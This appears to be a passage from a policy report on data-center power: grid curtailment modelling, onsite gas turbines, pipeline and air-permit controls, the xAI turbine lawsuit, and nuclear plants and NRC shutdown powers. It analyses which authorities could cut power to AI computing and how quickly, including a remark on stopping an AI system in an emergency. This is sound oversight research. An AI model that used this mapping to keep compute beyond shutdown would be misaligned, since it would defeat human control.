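Suppose a region has just enough power plants, plus the required reserve, for a peak of 50,000 MW. It then adds 2,000 MW of data centers that run at a constant rate. When other customers use 47,000 MW, the region can supply everyone. When they use 49,000 MW, the data centers have to cut their demand by half. When they use the full 50,000 MW, the data centers have to cut all of their demand, though this might happen for only one hour a year.

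Johnson and colleagues modeled this across 16 American regions. They held power plants and batteries at their 2024 levels, added between 10 and 150 GW of constant demand, and had the model place it where it would cause the least trouble. They set the price of curtailment at $100,000 per MWh so the model would use it only as a last resort. Except in the second column, the table shows averages across the regions, weighted by how much new demand each received.

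| New demand | Regions needing a cut above 90% in at least one hour | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut above 25% | Hours with a cut above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 7 of 16 | 2 | 1 | Under 1 |
| 50 GW | 14 of 16 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 100 GW | 15 of 16 | 146 | 66 | 3 |
| 150 GW | 15 of 16 | 459 | 217 | 8 |

At 50 GW, the new sites would lose less than 0.1% of their annual energy. No region would need cuts in more than 20 hours of the year, and no single event would last longer than eight hours. An annual percentage doesn't show how deep the cuts are. Johnson and colleagues point out that losing 0.25% of a year's energy could mean one complete outage of 22 hours, or 175 hours with a cut of only 12.5%. A site could handle the 12.5% cut with software, but in a complete outage it would have to shut down or find another source of power.

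The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that every region has exactly the reserve it needs. A region that had extra power plants in 2024 could take some new demand without any cuts, and its later cuts would be shallower. Johnson and colleagues describe their estimates of how much demand the grid can add as upper bounds, because the model leaves out local power lines, sudden plant failures and years with worse weather. That is probably right on balance, but the assumption about reserves makes the estimates lower.

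If the finding is roughly correct, slowing the computing won't be enough. The field trials cut demand by 40% at most, and in Lu and Xu's model even idling the chips leaves about a quarter of the demand. A site that faces a cut of more than 90% has to shut down almost completely or supply nearly all of its own power.

An AI company will often do better to supply its own power than to shut down. Shutting down a large cluster leaves very expensive chips idle, and the interruption lasts longer than the power cut because the machines have to stop safely and start again. Many data centers already have diesel generators for blackouts, so using them for curtailment adds little cost beyond fuel. Running at 100 MW for twenty hours would take about 140,000 gallons of diesel, or $560,000 at $4 a gallon. A site with a 48-hour tank could do this without a delivery, and would use a fifth of a 100-hour permit.

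The incentive is stronger for a site that would otherwise have skipped full backup. A company that only trains models might accept an occasional blackout, since it can restart from its last checkpoint. But if it can connect years earlier by agreeing to deep cuts in its grid power, it has to plan for those cuts, and generators that cover the whole site let it make them with little disruption. Texas law already lets sites with backup generators comply with an emergency order by running them. The same generators would work equally well during any other disconnection.

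Data centers might have less incentive to buy generators if the rules limited how deep a cut could go. A site that had to cut its power use by at most 25% for three hours could probably comply with software alone. Johnson and colleagues recommend that rules specify the depth, frequency and duration of cuts instead of a share of annual energy. But shallow cuts would let fewer data centers connect, because in the model nearly all of the new demand has to disappear in the grid's worst hour.

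Diesel generators become less practical as the number of data centers grows. With 100 GW of new demand, an average site would face cuts in 146 hours a year, more than a 100-hour generator permit allows. It could stay within the permit by slowing its computing during smaller cuts and running the generators only in the 66 hours when cuts exceed 25%. At 150 GW, even with that approach, the generators would have to run for 217 hours.

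Location could cause the same problem much sooner. Developers aren't building data centers where the model would place them. The South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, is on course for about 13 GW of new data centers by 2030, while the model would put less than 4 GW there. If the region built no new power plants, its data centers would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year, spread over 88 events. A site there would then have good reason to install turbines that can run all year instead of more diesel generators.

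## How far do onsite gas turbines free a data center from the grid?

A diesel generator can run only until its tank is empty, but a gas turbine takes its fuel from a pipeline, so it can power a data center all year as long as the gas keeps flowing and the air permit allows it. A site with enough turbines needs no grid connection, and if it has none, an electric utility can't shut off its power. The site still depends on a pipeline company, and regulators and courts can limit how it runs its turbines.

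Developers also use piston engines and fuel cells that run on natural gas. These depend on the pipeline in the same way.

### Four ways to use onsite gas

What happens when a utility opens the grid breaker depends on how the site uses its turbines.

| Arrangement | What the turbines do | What happens when the grid breaker opens |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Power the site until its grid connection is ready | Nothing before the site connects. Afterwards, it depends on whether the turbines are still there |
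| Side-by-side supply | Run together with grid power | The turbines may shut down too, leaving the site on batteries and diesel |
| Islanding | Run beside the grid or stand by, with controls for separating from it | Computing continues, up to what the turbines can supply |
| No connection | Supply all the power permanently | There is no grid breaker |

Meta's data center in El Paso is an example of using onsite gas generation as a bridge to a grid connection. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that 813 small gas generators, totaling 366 MW, will power the site without a grid connection for five years. The local utility may then connect it. Thomas finds the same sequence at many sites, with the onsite power plant first and the grid connection later.

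A data center that runs on its own turbines and the grid at the same time can lose both when it is disconnected from the grid. Suppose it uses 500 MW, with 300 MW from its turbines and 200 MW from the grid. When the breaker connecting it to the grid opens, the whole 500 MW load suddenly falls on the turbines. They slow down, and within seconds their protective relays disconnect them. Utilities also commonly require onsite generators to shut off when the grid line goes dead, so that they don't electrify a line that repair crews think is safe.

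A site designed for islanding prevents this with controls that separate it from the grid, drop 200 MW of computing almost at once, and have a turbine or battery set the frequency for the rest of the site. The other 300 MW of computing keeps running.

### How much onsite gas there is

Thomas, who runs the energy-project tracking company Cleanview, counted 59 American data centers that plan to generate about 90 GW themselves, nearly all of it from gas. He compiled the list from permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases, then checked construction on satellite images. In mid-2026, only about 2 GW was running, at four projects. Another 1.1 GW was under construction, 32.5 GW had permits, and 53.3 GW had only been announced or was in early planning.

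Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, gives a much higher figure from the group's tracker: 189 GW of gas plants in development to power American data centers directly, with 16.9 GW under construction. The tracker counts plants of 50 MW or more and includes any whose main purpose is to serve data centers, whether or not they are behind the meter, so some of that capacity may reach its customers through the grid. More than half of the data center projects haven't named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and Martos considers it nearly impossible to tell which projects are realistic.

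In March, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 2 GW of onsite gas power running at data centers worldwide and 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90% of those projects were in the United States. Counts of planned capacity differ widely, but the two that cover running plants both show very little capacity operating so far.

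Equipment orders are better evidence than announcements, because a buyer loses money by canceling. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put firm orders at 75 GW. The energy data company Enverus is more cautious and expects onsite generation to serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36% of the capacity that American data centers will add in that time (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). If that is right, most new data center capacity will still rely on the grid, but a large minority will run on onsite power.

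Data centers install onsite gas turbines mainly to open sooner. A grid connection in parts of Virginia can take seven years, and Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a 500 MW site that opens three years early gains at least $15 billion in revenue, which can cover the cost of many inefficient turbines.

Curtailment rules may add to the incentive. Thomas suggests that Senate Bill 6 accelerated the trend in Texas, and White & Case expects that 30-minute shutdown orders like those at Goodnight could push developers toward off-grid microgrids. The rules' effect is hard to measure because developers also want to avoid the interconnection queue.

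### Memphis, Abilene and Goodnight

About three quarters of the onsite gas capacity that Thomas found running belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers had 1,498 MW of turbines in mid-2026. The turbines for Colossus 2 are in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis. The number of turbines there grew from 18 in summer 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

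Many of xAI's turbines arrived on trailers. One common model, GE Vernova's TM2500, produces 35 MW, and the manufacturer says it can install one in 14 days. In its share prospectus, SpaceX says its AI data centers run "significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology", as quoted in Eka VC's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*.

In January 2026, Crusoe finished ten turbines with a combined 360 MW in Abilene, Texas, at the first campus of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners. Crusoe plans about 1 GW there. Thomas expects the turbines to power large training runs until the full grid connection is ready, and to serve as backup after that. Crusoe, however, told the news site Floodlight that they are only for backup, although their air permit allows continuous use, according to The Texas Tribune. Either way, Abilene could end up with backup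 that can run for months, if its controls let it separate from the grid.

Crusoe's Goodnight campus combines two of the four arrangements. In January 2026, Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 933 MW gas plant there. Documents that Cleanview obtained show the plant powering two buildings that are off the grid. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* identifies them as buildings 5 and 6 and describes the other four as grid-connected. The PUCT's curtailment orders for the data centers sharing the wind farm's connection would therefore leave the computers in buildings 5 and 6 running.

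The Goodnight plant will have 20 turbines, some rebuilt from Boeing 747 engines. Plans for the campus also include about 519 MW of backup diesel generators and, by Cleanview's estimate, about 1 GW of batteries.

Other developers plan whole campuses without a grid connection. Joule Capital Partners has ordered 4 GW of Caterpillar piston engines for a site in Utah, and the Monarch campus in West Virginia has ordered 2 GW. Each engine produces about 2 MW, so Monarch alone needs around a thousand. Thomas cautions that nobody has run these engines at anything like that scale.

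### Running without the grid

If a data center on the grid loses one of its own turbines, it can draw the missing power from thousands of other generators. An off-grid site needs its own spare capacity, which is one reason developers prefer many small turbines. If a site depends on a single 400 MW turbine, a failure cuts off all its power, whereas losing one of twenty 20 MW turbines cuts supply by only 5%.

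Suppose a site needs 400 MW and buys 20 MW turbines, each of which is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. With 22 turbines, the site would be short of power whenever three or more were down, or about 830 hours a year. With 24, it would be short for only about 52 hours. The two extra turbines cut the expected hours of shortage by a factor of 16, but the site now owns 20% more turbines than it needs to produce 400 MW. The calculation also leaves out failures with a shared cause, such as a drop in gas pressure, which could stop all 24 turbines at once.

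An off-grid site also has to cope with its own swings in demand. When an AI training run makes demand jump or drop, the turbines slow down or speed up. The frequency initially changes at this rate:

*change in frequency per second = 60 Hz × P ÷ (2 × H × S)*

Here P is the sudden mismatch between supply and demand, and S is the combined rating of the running turbines. H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full power. If demand jumps by 100 MW on 1,000 MW of turbines with an inertia constant of three seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 1 Hz per second. The same jump would lower the frequency of the Texas grid by only a few hundredths of a hertz.

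Turbines can't increase or cut their fuel burn fast enough to match sudden swings in an AI data center's load. Even Caterpillar's engines, which are among the quickest, need about seven seconds to go from zero to full load. Batteries respond in milliseconds, so developers install them to absorb the swings. S&P Global analysts list smoothing AI loads and supporting onsite gas among the main uses of batteries at data centers.

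Smoothing takes a lot of power but little energy. If the engines take seven seconds to catch up with a 100 MW jump, the battery has to supply only about 0.1 MWh. Developers are buying far more storage than that. Meta's planned 350 MW gas plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have batteries that can deliver 339 MW and hold 678 MWh. They could run nearly the whole site for two hours after the turbines stopped, if fully charged. Thomas estimates that xAI is aiming for about 1 GW of batteries at Memphis.

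After a complete shutdown, an off-grid site can't use grid power to restart. Caterpillar's engines can start by themselves in under ten seconds, but many turbines need a battery or a smaller generator to turn them first.

### A fifth of a billion cubic feet a day

The turbines' fuel use depends on their heat rate, the fuel energy they need to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so a perfectly efficient turbine would have a heat rate of 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) divides large new turbines that don't run most of the time into more and less efficient groups at 38% efficiency. At that efficiency, the heat rate is 3,412 ÷ 0.38, or about 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

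A 1,000 MW site uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, and its turbines burn gas containing about 216 billion Btu to generate it. At about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, the site needs about 208 million cubic feet of natural gas a day, more than what a million average American homes use.

The Goodnight permit suggests a similar heat rate. Cleanview reports that the plant could emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which works out to about 9,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour if those are short tons and the figure assumes full power all year. The older trailer turbines are probably less efficient, so a site that relies on them would need more gas.

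Storing this much fuel is difficult. Cooling gas into a liquid shrinks it about 600-fold, but one day's supply would still take up 2.6 million gallons, or 260 tanker trucks. A tank like those at export terminals, which hold about 42 million gallons, would store enough for 16 days. But it would take years to plan and build, making it unattractive to a developer who chose turbines to avoid a long wait. Underground caverns can hold much more, but only where the geology is right, and the gas usually reaches its users through pipelines.

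Some turbines can switch to diesel, but over several weeks a site this large would have the same trouble getting diesel delivered as one with diesel generators.

Without storage, an off-grid data center depends on its gas pipeline from hour to hour. In 2026, New Mexico blocked a pipeline planned for Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus with a planned 2.45 GW onsite plant. Thomas therefore expects the campus to miss its 2027 target. The developers have since replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, but these also run on natural gas.

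### Who can close the valve

The pipeline company controls the valves upstream of the site's gas meter, and grid operators and electric utilities normally have no authority over them. FERC regulates interstate pipelines, and state agencies regulate those that stay within a state. In Texas, that agency is the Railroad Commission, which now oversees oil and gas.

A pipeline company can legally reduce a customer's gas deliveries only when its contracts and regulated terms of service allow it. Customers with *interruptible* service lose gas first when the pipeline is full. Customers with *firm* service pay to reserve capacity and normally lose gas only when something goes wrong, such as a compressor breaking or the wells producing too little gas.

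When gas runs short, curtailment rules rank customers by how they use it. The Texas rule, which the Railroad Commission adopted in 2022, puts homes, hospitals and other "human needs" customers first and power plants second, ahead of factories. An off-grid data center's turbines might not qualify for the second rank, because the rule defines power plants by their registration with the body that balances the grid, and a plant that never connects may not be registered. The data center could then rank with large industrial users and lose its gas before the plants that supply the grid.

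The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 also lets the president declare a natural gas supply emergency and, if other measures fail, allocate gas to high-priority users such as homes and hospitals. Like the Texas rule, this power is meant to keep people warm and doesn't depend on what a data center is computing.

Curtailing gas deliveries usually takes longer than opening a breaker. Pipeline operators schedule deliveries daily and revise the schedule a few times a day, so a customer often has hours of warning. But if the valve is remotely controlled, control-room staff can shut it within minutes; otherwise, a technician has to drive to it. Federal safety rules require operators of most large pipelines built since 2023 to close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture.

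The turbines may keep running briefly after the valve closes, because the pipe beyond it is still full of compressed gas. A ten-mile spur from the main pipeline, two feet across, would hold enough to run a 1,000 MW site for a little over half an hour, if the turbines can use the gas as its pressure falls from 800 to 400 pounds per square inch. A short spur would run down in a few minutes. Batteries and diesel could then keep some of the computers running longer.

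Cold weather can interrupt the gas supply, as it did at Texas wells in February 2021. In a repeat of that storm, ERCOT couldn't order an off-grid data center to curtail, but the site might lose its fuel anyway. Power plants on the grid could lose their fuel at the same time, so the backup connection that some sites plan to add later would be least reliable when their own turbines had no gas.

### Air permits and the case against xAI

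Large gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or run a major source of pollution, and states issue most of these permits. An agency could refuse a permit, or a court could order a plant that lacks one to stop running.

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines in Southaven didn't need air permits. The regulator called them mobile, because each was on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026. Its complaint lists at least 27 turbines totaling at least 495 MW and alleges that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

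In its suit, the NAACP asks the court to make xAI install better pollution controls and stop running turbines without permits, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. The NAACP also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.

Penalties alone might not change xAI's behavior. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day, the maximum penalty would be about $3.4 million a day. By Thomas's revenue estimate, 495 MW of AI computing earns about $15 million a day. An order to stop the turbines would have a much greater effect.

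The federal government has treated the suit as a threat to the computing. In June 2026, the Justice Department argued that the NAACP was "seeking to shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations, according to Mississippi Free Press. In October, xAI supported the government's request to pause the case, telling a federal appeals court that the military relied on its AI model, Grok, for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

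The district court has so far let the suit proceed. On October 19, it refused the Justice Department's request to end the case. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines aren't "mobile sources" under the air rules that apply in Mississippi and that the regulator's view didn't bind the court. The ruling doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

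On October 23, the government also asked the court to declare that the suit can't continue over federal objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). A decision in the government's favor would let a president protect a data center's power plant from private lawsuits under the Clean Air Act.

Even if the NAACP wins its case outright, Colossus 2 might not be shut down for long. In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines at Southaven to replace the 27 without permits, according to Mississippi Free Press. The NAACP and two other groups have appealed that permit. If it is upheld, xAI can run the data center on the permitted turbines. The number of turbines at the site roughly doubled while lawyers argued over whether the case could proceed.

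New federal rules may make the trailer strategy harder to repeat. In January 2026, the EPA created a category for temporary turbines, with lighter monitoring and a looser emissions limit than for some permanent ones. It covers turbines that burn up to 850 million Btu an hour, or about 95 MW at the heat rate above, so a TM2500 would qualify. But a turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses the status for its whole period of operation, and the owner can't restart the 24-month period by replacing it with another temporary turbine.

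The EPA rule also has an exemption for portable turbines that count as "nonroad engines", but according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*, owners can't use it until the agency writes separate emissions standards for those turbines.

Air permits give authorities more control in some states than in others. In New Jersey, permit problems have delayed a 400 MW gas plant that was to power a data center for Microsoft. Texas approves plants more readily. Hester (2026) describes a permit, which the developer calls the largest in the country, for 7.65 GW of gas generation on a single ranch in Pecos County. Smaller Texas plants can use a quick permit that requires no environmental study or public notice, and experts told The Texas Tribune that the public often never hears of these plants.

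Permits probably constrain a site most before it opens, when a refusal leaves it with no power. Once the turbines are running, an agency or a private group usually has to go to court to stop them, which can take years. That would be far too slow to stop a particular AI system in an emergency, unless a judge issued an immediate order.

### State laws for off-grid suppliers

A company that sells electricity is usually a public utility under state law. It may need approval for its prices and plants, and an existing utility may have the exclusive right to serve the area. This can be a problem for off-grid data centers because many don't own their power plants. The pipeline company Williams, for example, is building gas plants in Ohio to serve Meta.

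Some states make it easier for private companies to supply power. New Hampshire's House Bill 672, passed in 2025, exempts suppliers with no connection to the grid from most utility regulation. Utah's Senate Bill 132, from the same year, lets private companies supply very large customers through closed systems separate from the utility's network. In Texas, a company that generates power only for itself or its tenants generally doesn't count as an electric utility.

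Other laws make onsite plants easier to build without exempting them altogether. Ohio's House Bill 15 gives developers a decision on behind-the-meter generation within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. New Mexico's House Bill 93 lets operators of microgrids, which are small self-contained power networks, bypass the state's renewable energy requirements. Thomas connects both laws to the concentration of projects in those states.

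A plant exempt from utility regulation must still comply with air-pollution law, and it keeps the same priority for gas in a shortage. But the state loses the system through which it exercises its electrical emergency powers. No utility has a curtailment protocol for an off-grid site or a breaker to disconnect it, and ERCOT doesn't count the site's demand when it allocates load shedding. NERC's reliability standards don't cover the site either, because they apply to the interconnected grid.

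Texas may not have a full list of sites with no grid connection. ERCOT told Utility Dive that they would generally fall outside its interconnection process, though they might still have to register with the PUCT. Without a full list, air permits and pipeline contracts would be the best records of where the plants are and how much power they can produce.

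## Does a dedicated nuclear plant put a data center out of the grid operator's reach?

A nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, so a data center powered by one doesn't depend on a pipeline from hour to hour. But many of the nuclear plants under contract to technology companies deliver their power over the grid, so a utility can cut off the data center like any other customer. Even a data center connected directly to a large reactor depends on the grid, because the reactor itself needs it.

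### What "dedicated" can mean

Microsoft's deal for the Crane plant in Pennsylvania is a contract for power delivered over the grid. Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, is an 835 MW reactor that closed in 2019. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the plant's power for 20 years, and the owner, Constellation, has been aiming to restart it in 2027. Crane will feed PJM's grid, and Microsoft's data centers will draw from that grid at other locations. If a utility disconnects one of those data centers, the reactor will keep running and its power will go to other customers.

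Amazon first planned a direct link. In March 2024, it bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania, from the plant's main owner, Talen Energy. Talen was to supply up to 960 MW without sending it over the grid. The plant's connection agreement allowed 300 MW of this, and PJM asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW. The utilities AEP and Exelon objected that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying its share, which they put at up to $140 million a year.

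FERC rejected the request in November 2024, finding that PJM hadn't justified the special terms. The decision covered one agreement and didn't ban direct links in general, but Talen and Amazon changed their plan. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW, which the local utility, PPL, delivers over the grid. So PPL can disconnect the data center without affecting the reactors next door. FERC has since ordered PJM to create clearer services for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

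A company could also build a small reactor for one site and never connect it to the grid. The table shows what a utility could do with its breakers in each case.

| Arrangement | Opening the data center's grid breaker | Opening the plant's grid breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for power over the grid (Crane, and Susquehanna under the new contract) | The data center goes to backup; the reactor keeps running | The reactor probably shuts down; the data center still has grid power |
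| Large reactor behind the meter (Susquehanna as first planned) | The data center has no grid breaker of its own | The reactor probably shuts down; the data center goes to backup |
| Small reactor with no grid connection | There is no grid breaker | There is no grid breaker |

### Why large reactors need the grid

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. A 1,200 MW reactor makes about 3,600 MW of heat at full power. It still makes more than 200 MW just after shutdown and nearly 20 MW a day later. Pumps have to carry this heat away, and in most of today's reactors the pumps need electricity from outside the plant.

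The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American commercial reactors, generally requires a plant to have onsite emergency generators and two independent circuits connecting its safety systems to the grid. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid supply, a tsunami then flooded most of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

The license also limits how long a reactor may run without the grid. Under the standard terms for a common type of large American reactor, operators have 24 hours to restore at least one of the two circuits. If they can't, they have six more hours to shut the reactor down. The NRC can grant a short exception, but operators can't rely on one to power a data center for weeks.

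Most American reactors wouldn't last that long anyway. When a plant running at full power loses its grid connection, its turbines have almost nothing left to drive, so they speed up. Valves cut off the steam within a fraction of a second, but the reactor is still making heat. Automatic systems then shut the reactor down unless the plant can send all the surplus steam around the turbines to its condensers, which turn it back into water.

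Some reactors can drop to *house load*, the electricity the plant itself uses, usually about 5% of its output. In the blackout of August 14, 2003, nine American reactors shut down, while four in Ontario kept running at reduced power and were ready to reconnect within hours. This ability depends on the reactor's design, and a plant without it may need several days to return to service.

### Islanding a reactor with a data center

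A large data center behind the meter might make it easier for a reactor to keep running after losing the grid, because the turbines would still have a load. Suppose two reactors together produce 2,400 MW, of which a data center uses 1,200 MW and the grid takes the rest. If the grid breaker opens, the turbines lose only half their load.

With an inertia constant of four seconds, the frequency would start to rise at 3.75 Hz per second. If the steam valves didn't move, the turbines would take 1.6 seconds to reach 110% of normal speed, which is roughly where their protection shuts them down. Many American reactors can keep running after a sudden loss of about half their load by throttling the turbines and sending surplus steam to the condensers, so a plant like this might stay on.

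The data center would also have to keep drawing power from the plant. In Virginia, controls at data centers switched whole sites to backup power after a few brief dips in voltage. If this one reacted the same way to the jump in frequency, the turbines would lose their remaining 1,200 MW of load and the reactors would almost certainly shut down.

Deliberate islanding would require turbine controls that can hold the frequency without the grid, enough steam bypass capacity, and a data center that tolerates the disturbance. It would probably also require batteries to absorb the swings in power demand from AI computing. The owner would need the NRC to accept a source of safety power other than the grid, which is the hardest part for an existing plant.

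A grid operator also has good reason not to open a nuclear plant's breaker just to stop a data center. Doing so could cut grid power to the plant's safety systems and take away power that other customers need. A NERC reliability standard requires grid companies to coordinate with nuclear plants on their offsite power. An authority that wanted to disconnect the data center would do better to open a breaker on the line between it and the plant, but the utility may not own that line.

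### What small reactors could change

Designers of small reactors try to remove the need for outside power, and NuScale's design is the clearest case. Its reactors sit in a pool of water and can cool themselves after a shutdown without pumps or electricity. The NRC exempted the design from the usual requirement for offsite circuits. NuScale says a plant can start without the grid and keep running while disconnected from it. Each reactor can send all its steam to the condenser, so it doesn't have to shut down when demand disappears.

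NuScale has regulatory approval for a 77 MW version of its reactor, but its first planned American plant was canceled in 2023 after costs rose and too few utilities signed up. The claims about islanding therefore rest on design and analysis, not on experience from a commercial plant.

An off-grid site would also need spare reactors. A 400 MW data center could run on six 77 MW units, which produce 462 MW together. With one unit down for refueling, it would have 385 MW, which is 15 MW short. To cover a second unit failing at the same time, it would need eight units, or 616 MW. That is 54% more than the data center uses, and the extra capacity would be expensive because these reactors cost far more per megawatt than gas turbines.

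Many of the small reactors that technology companies have backed would feed the grid. Kairos Power's Hermes 2 in Tennessee is to supply up to 50 MW to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid from 2030, under a 2025 agreement with Google. Amazon is backing a plant in Washington state, where a public utility is to run X-energy reactors in the 2030s. A grid operator could cut off the data centers in both cases.

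Other projects are closer to a plant for a single site. Aalo Atomics broke ground in Idaho in August 2025 on a 10 MW test reactor meant to power an experimental data center beside it. Oklo, which wants to sell power directly to data centers, broke ground on its first plant in Idaho a month later. In January 2026, Meta agreed to support a 1,200 MW Oklo campus in Ohio, with a first phase planned for around 2030, but that campus is meant to supply the regional grid, which PJM operates. Given these sizes and dates, small reactors will do little to make large AI sites independent of the grid before the 2030s.

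### Amazon and Vistra at Comanche Peak

Comanche Peak, a 2,400 MW plant southwest of Fort Worth, is the best current test of a nuclear plant behind the meter. Its owner, Vistra, has agreed to sell Amazon 1,200 MW for 20 years. The contract includes options to extend it by up to 20 more years and to explore upgrades and new small reactors. Deliveries are to start in late 2027 and reach the full amount by 2032, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*.

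Vistra and Amazon have applied to the PUCT for a net metering arrangement (Docket 59399), because Texas requires approval to pair a large new data center with an existing plant. Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* (2026) reports that the data center would be fully behind the meter and that Amazon doesn't expect it ever to use grid power. Amazon would install backup generators that can carry the whole load and are not connected to the transmission grid.

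The applicants also offered, unprompted by ERCOT, to make all of the plant's capacity available to the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction. Crusoe had fought a similar condition at Goodnight. Interconnection.fyi attributes the difference to backup power. It infers that Crusoe lacked enough of it, based on an expert's testimony about the damage a fast shutdown would cause. Amazon can keep its computers running for a few hours without the reactors' output, so the promise is much less of a burden for it.

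In October 2026, ERCOT recommended approving the arrangement with curtailment conditions, according to the industry directory Baxtel. The PUCT has 60 days to rule after ERCOT files its recommendation, so its deadline should fall by the end of December. It does not appear to have ruled by early December. Baxtel also reports that Amazon was preparing the site in November, with up to 18 buildings planned on about 435 acres.

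The PUCT has already applied its 30-minute limit to gas as well as wind. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) reports that in May the PUCT approved pairing a 760 MW data center with a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County on the same terms as the first data center at Goodnight. White & Case expects the nuclear cases to show whether the PUCT will treat every technology alike. Chris Talley of GridTracker told Utility Dive that the PUCT's treatment of Comanche Peak would be "very telling".

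### Do the wind farm's conditions suit a reactor?

American operators usually run their reactors at steady full output. Fuel is a small part of a reactor's cost, so running at half power saves little money, and large changes in output need careful control. A condition requiring a reactor to raise its output by 1,200 MW in half an hour would therefore suit it poorly.

Under the Texas condition, only the data center has to adjust, and the reactors stay at the same output throughout. ERCOT first sends a notice to be ready, then an instruction that starts the 30-minute period. The data center switches to its generators, and the power it was using flows to the grid. ERCOT sends a third message when the data center may switch back.

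| Reactors running | Sent to the grid with the data center on reactor power | Sent to the grid with the data center on backup |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,200 MW | 2,400 MW |
| One, while the other refuels | 0 MW | 1,200 MW |

The condition arguably suits a reactor better than a wind farm, because a reactor nearly always has power to release, unlike Goodnight on a calm day. A reactor also fits the law's word "dispatchable" more naturally, although its operators seldom change its output on request.

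Switching the whole data center off the plant's supply at once could still cause trouble, because 1,200 MW would suddenly flow onto the grid. Based on the loss of 1,560 MW in West Texas in 2022, the grid's frequency might rise by about 0.18 Hz. The data center can avoid this by moving to its generators in stages over the half hour.

The arrangement also removes the main advantage of nuclear power when the grid is short of electricity. During an ERCOT emergency, the reactors would supply other Texans while Amazon's computers ran on backup power. If the backup is diesel, a four-hour shortage would use about 336,000 gallons, and a longer one would require about 270 tanker trucks a day. ERCOT can therefore separate the data center from its "dedicated" plant, after which the computers can run only as long as the backup lasts.

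### How the NRC can shut down a reactor

A data center powered by a reactor also depends on the NRC, which can change, suspend or revoke the reactor's license under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The grounds include a breach of the license or the NRC's rules, a false statement in an application, and new information that would have led the NRC to refuse the license.

It normally gives the owner a chance to respond before an order takes effect. But it can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful. Immediate shutdown works like this:

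1. The NRC issues a written order that explains the reasons and sets a deadline. Senior staff can do this without a vote of the commissioners.
2. The plant's own operators shut down the reactor. They can insert the control rods within seconds, but an orderly shutdown usually takes hours.
3. The owner can ask for a hearing and can ask the NRC to lift the immediate effect, for example because the order rests on mere suspicion. The reactor normally stays off in the meantime.
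4. The owner fixes the problem, and the NRC decides when the reactor may restart.

NRC inspectors work at every plant but don't run it, so an NRC order works only if the owner obeys it. Refusing would be unusually risky, because the owner can't operate without a license and a willful violation can be a crime.

The NRC has rarely used this power. In March 1979, it ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in the computer code used to check whether their pipes could withstand earthquakes. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

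The NRC has strong powers, but a utility's objections can delay their use, even when the danger comes from the reactor itself. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection. After the owner objected, the NRC let it run the plant until mid-February. Workers later found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

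These safety grounds concern the plant and the people who run it, and they don't cover what a customer does with the electricity. A separate section of the Act lets the NRC suspend licenses for the common defense and security, but only after Congress has declared a war or national emergency.

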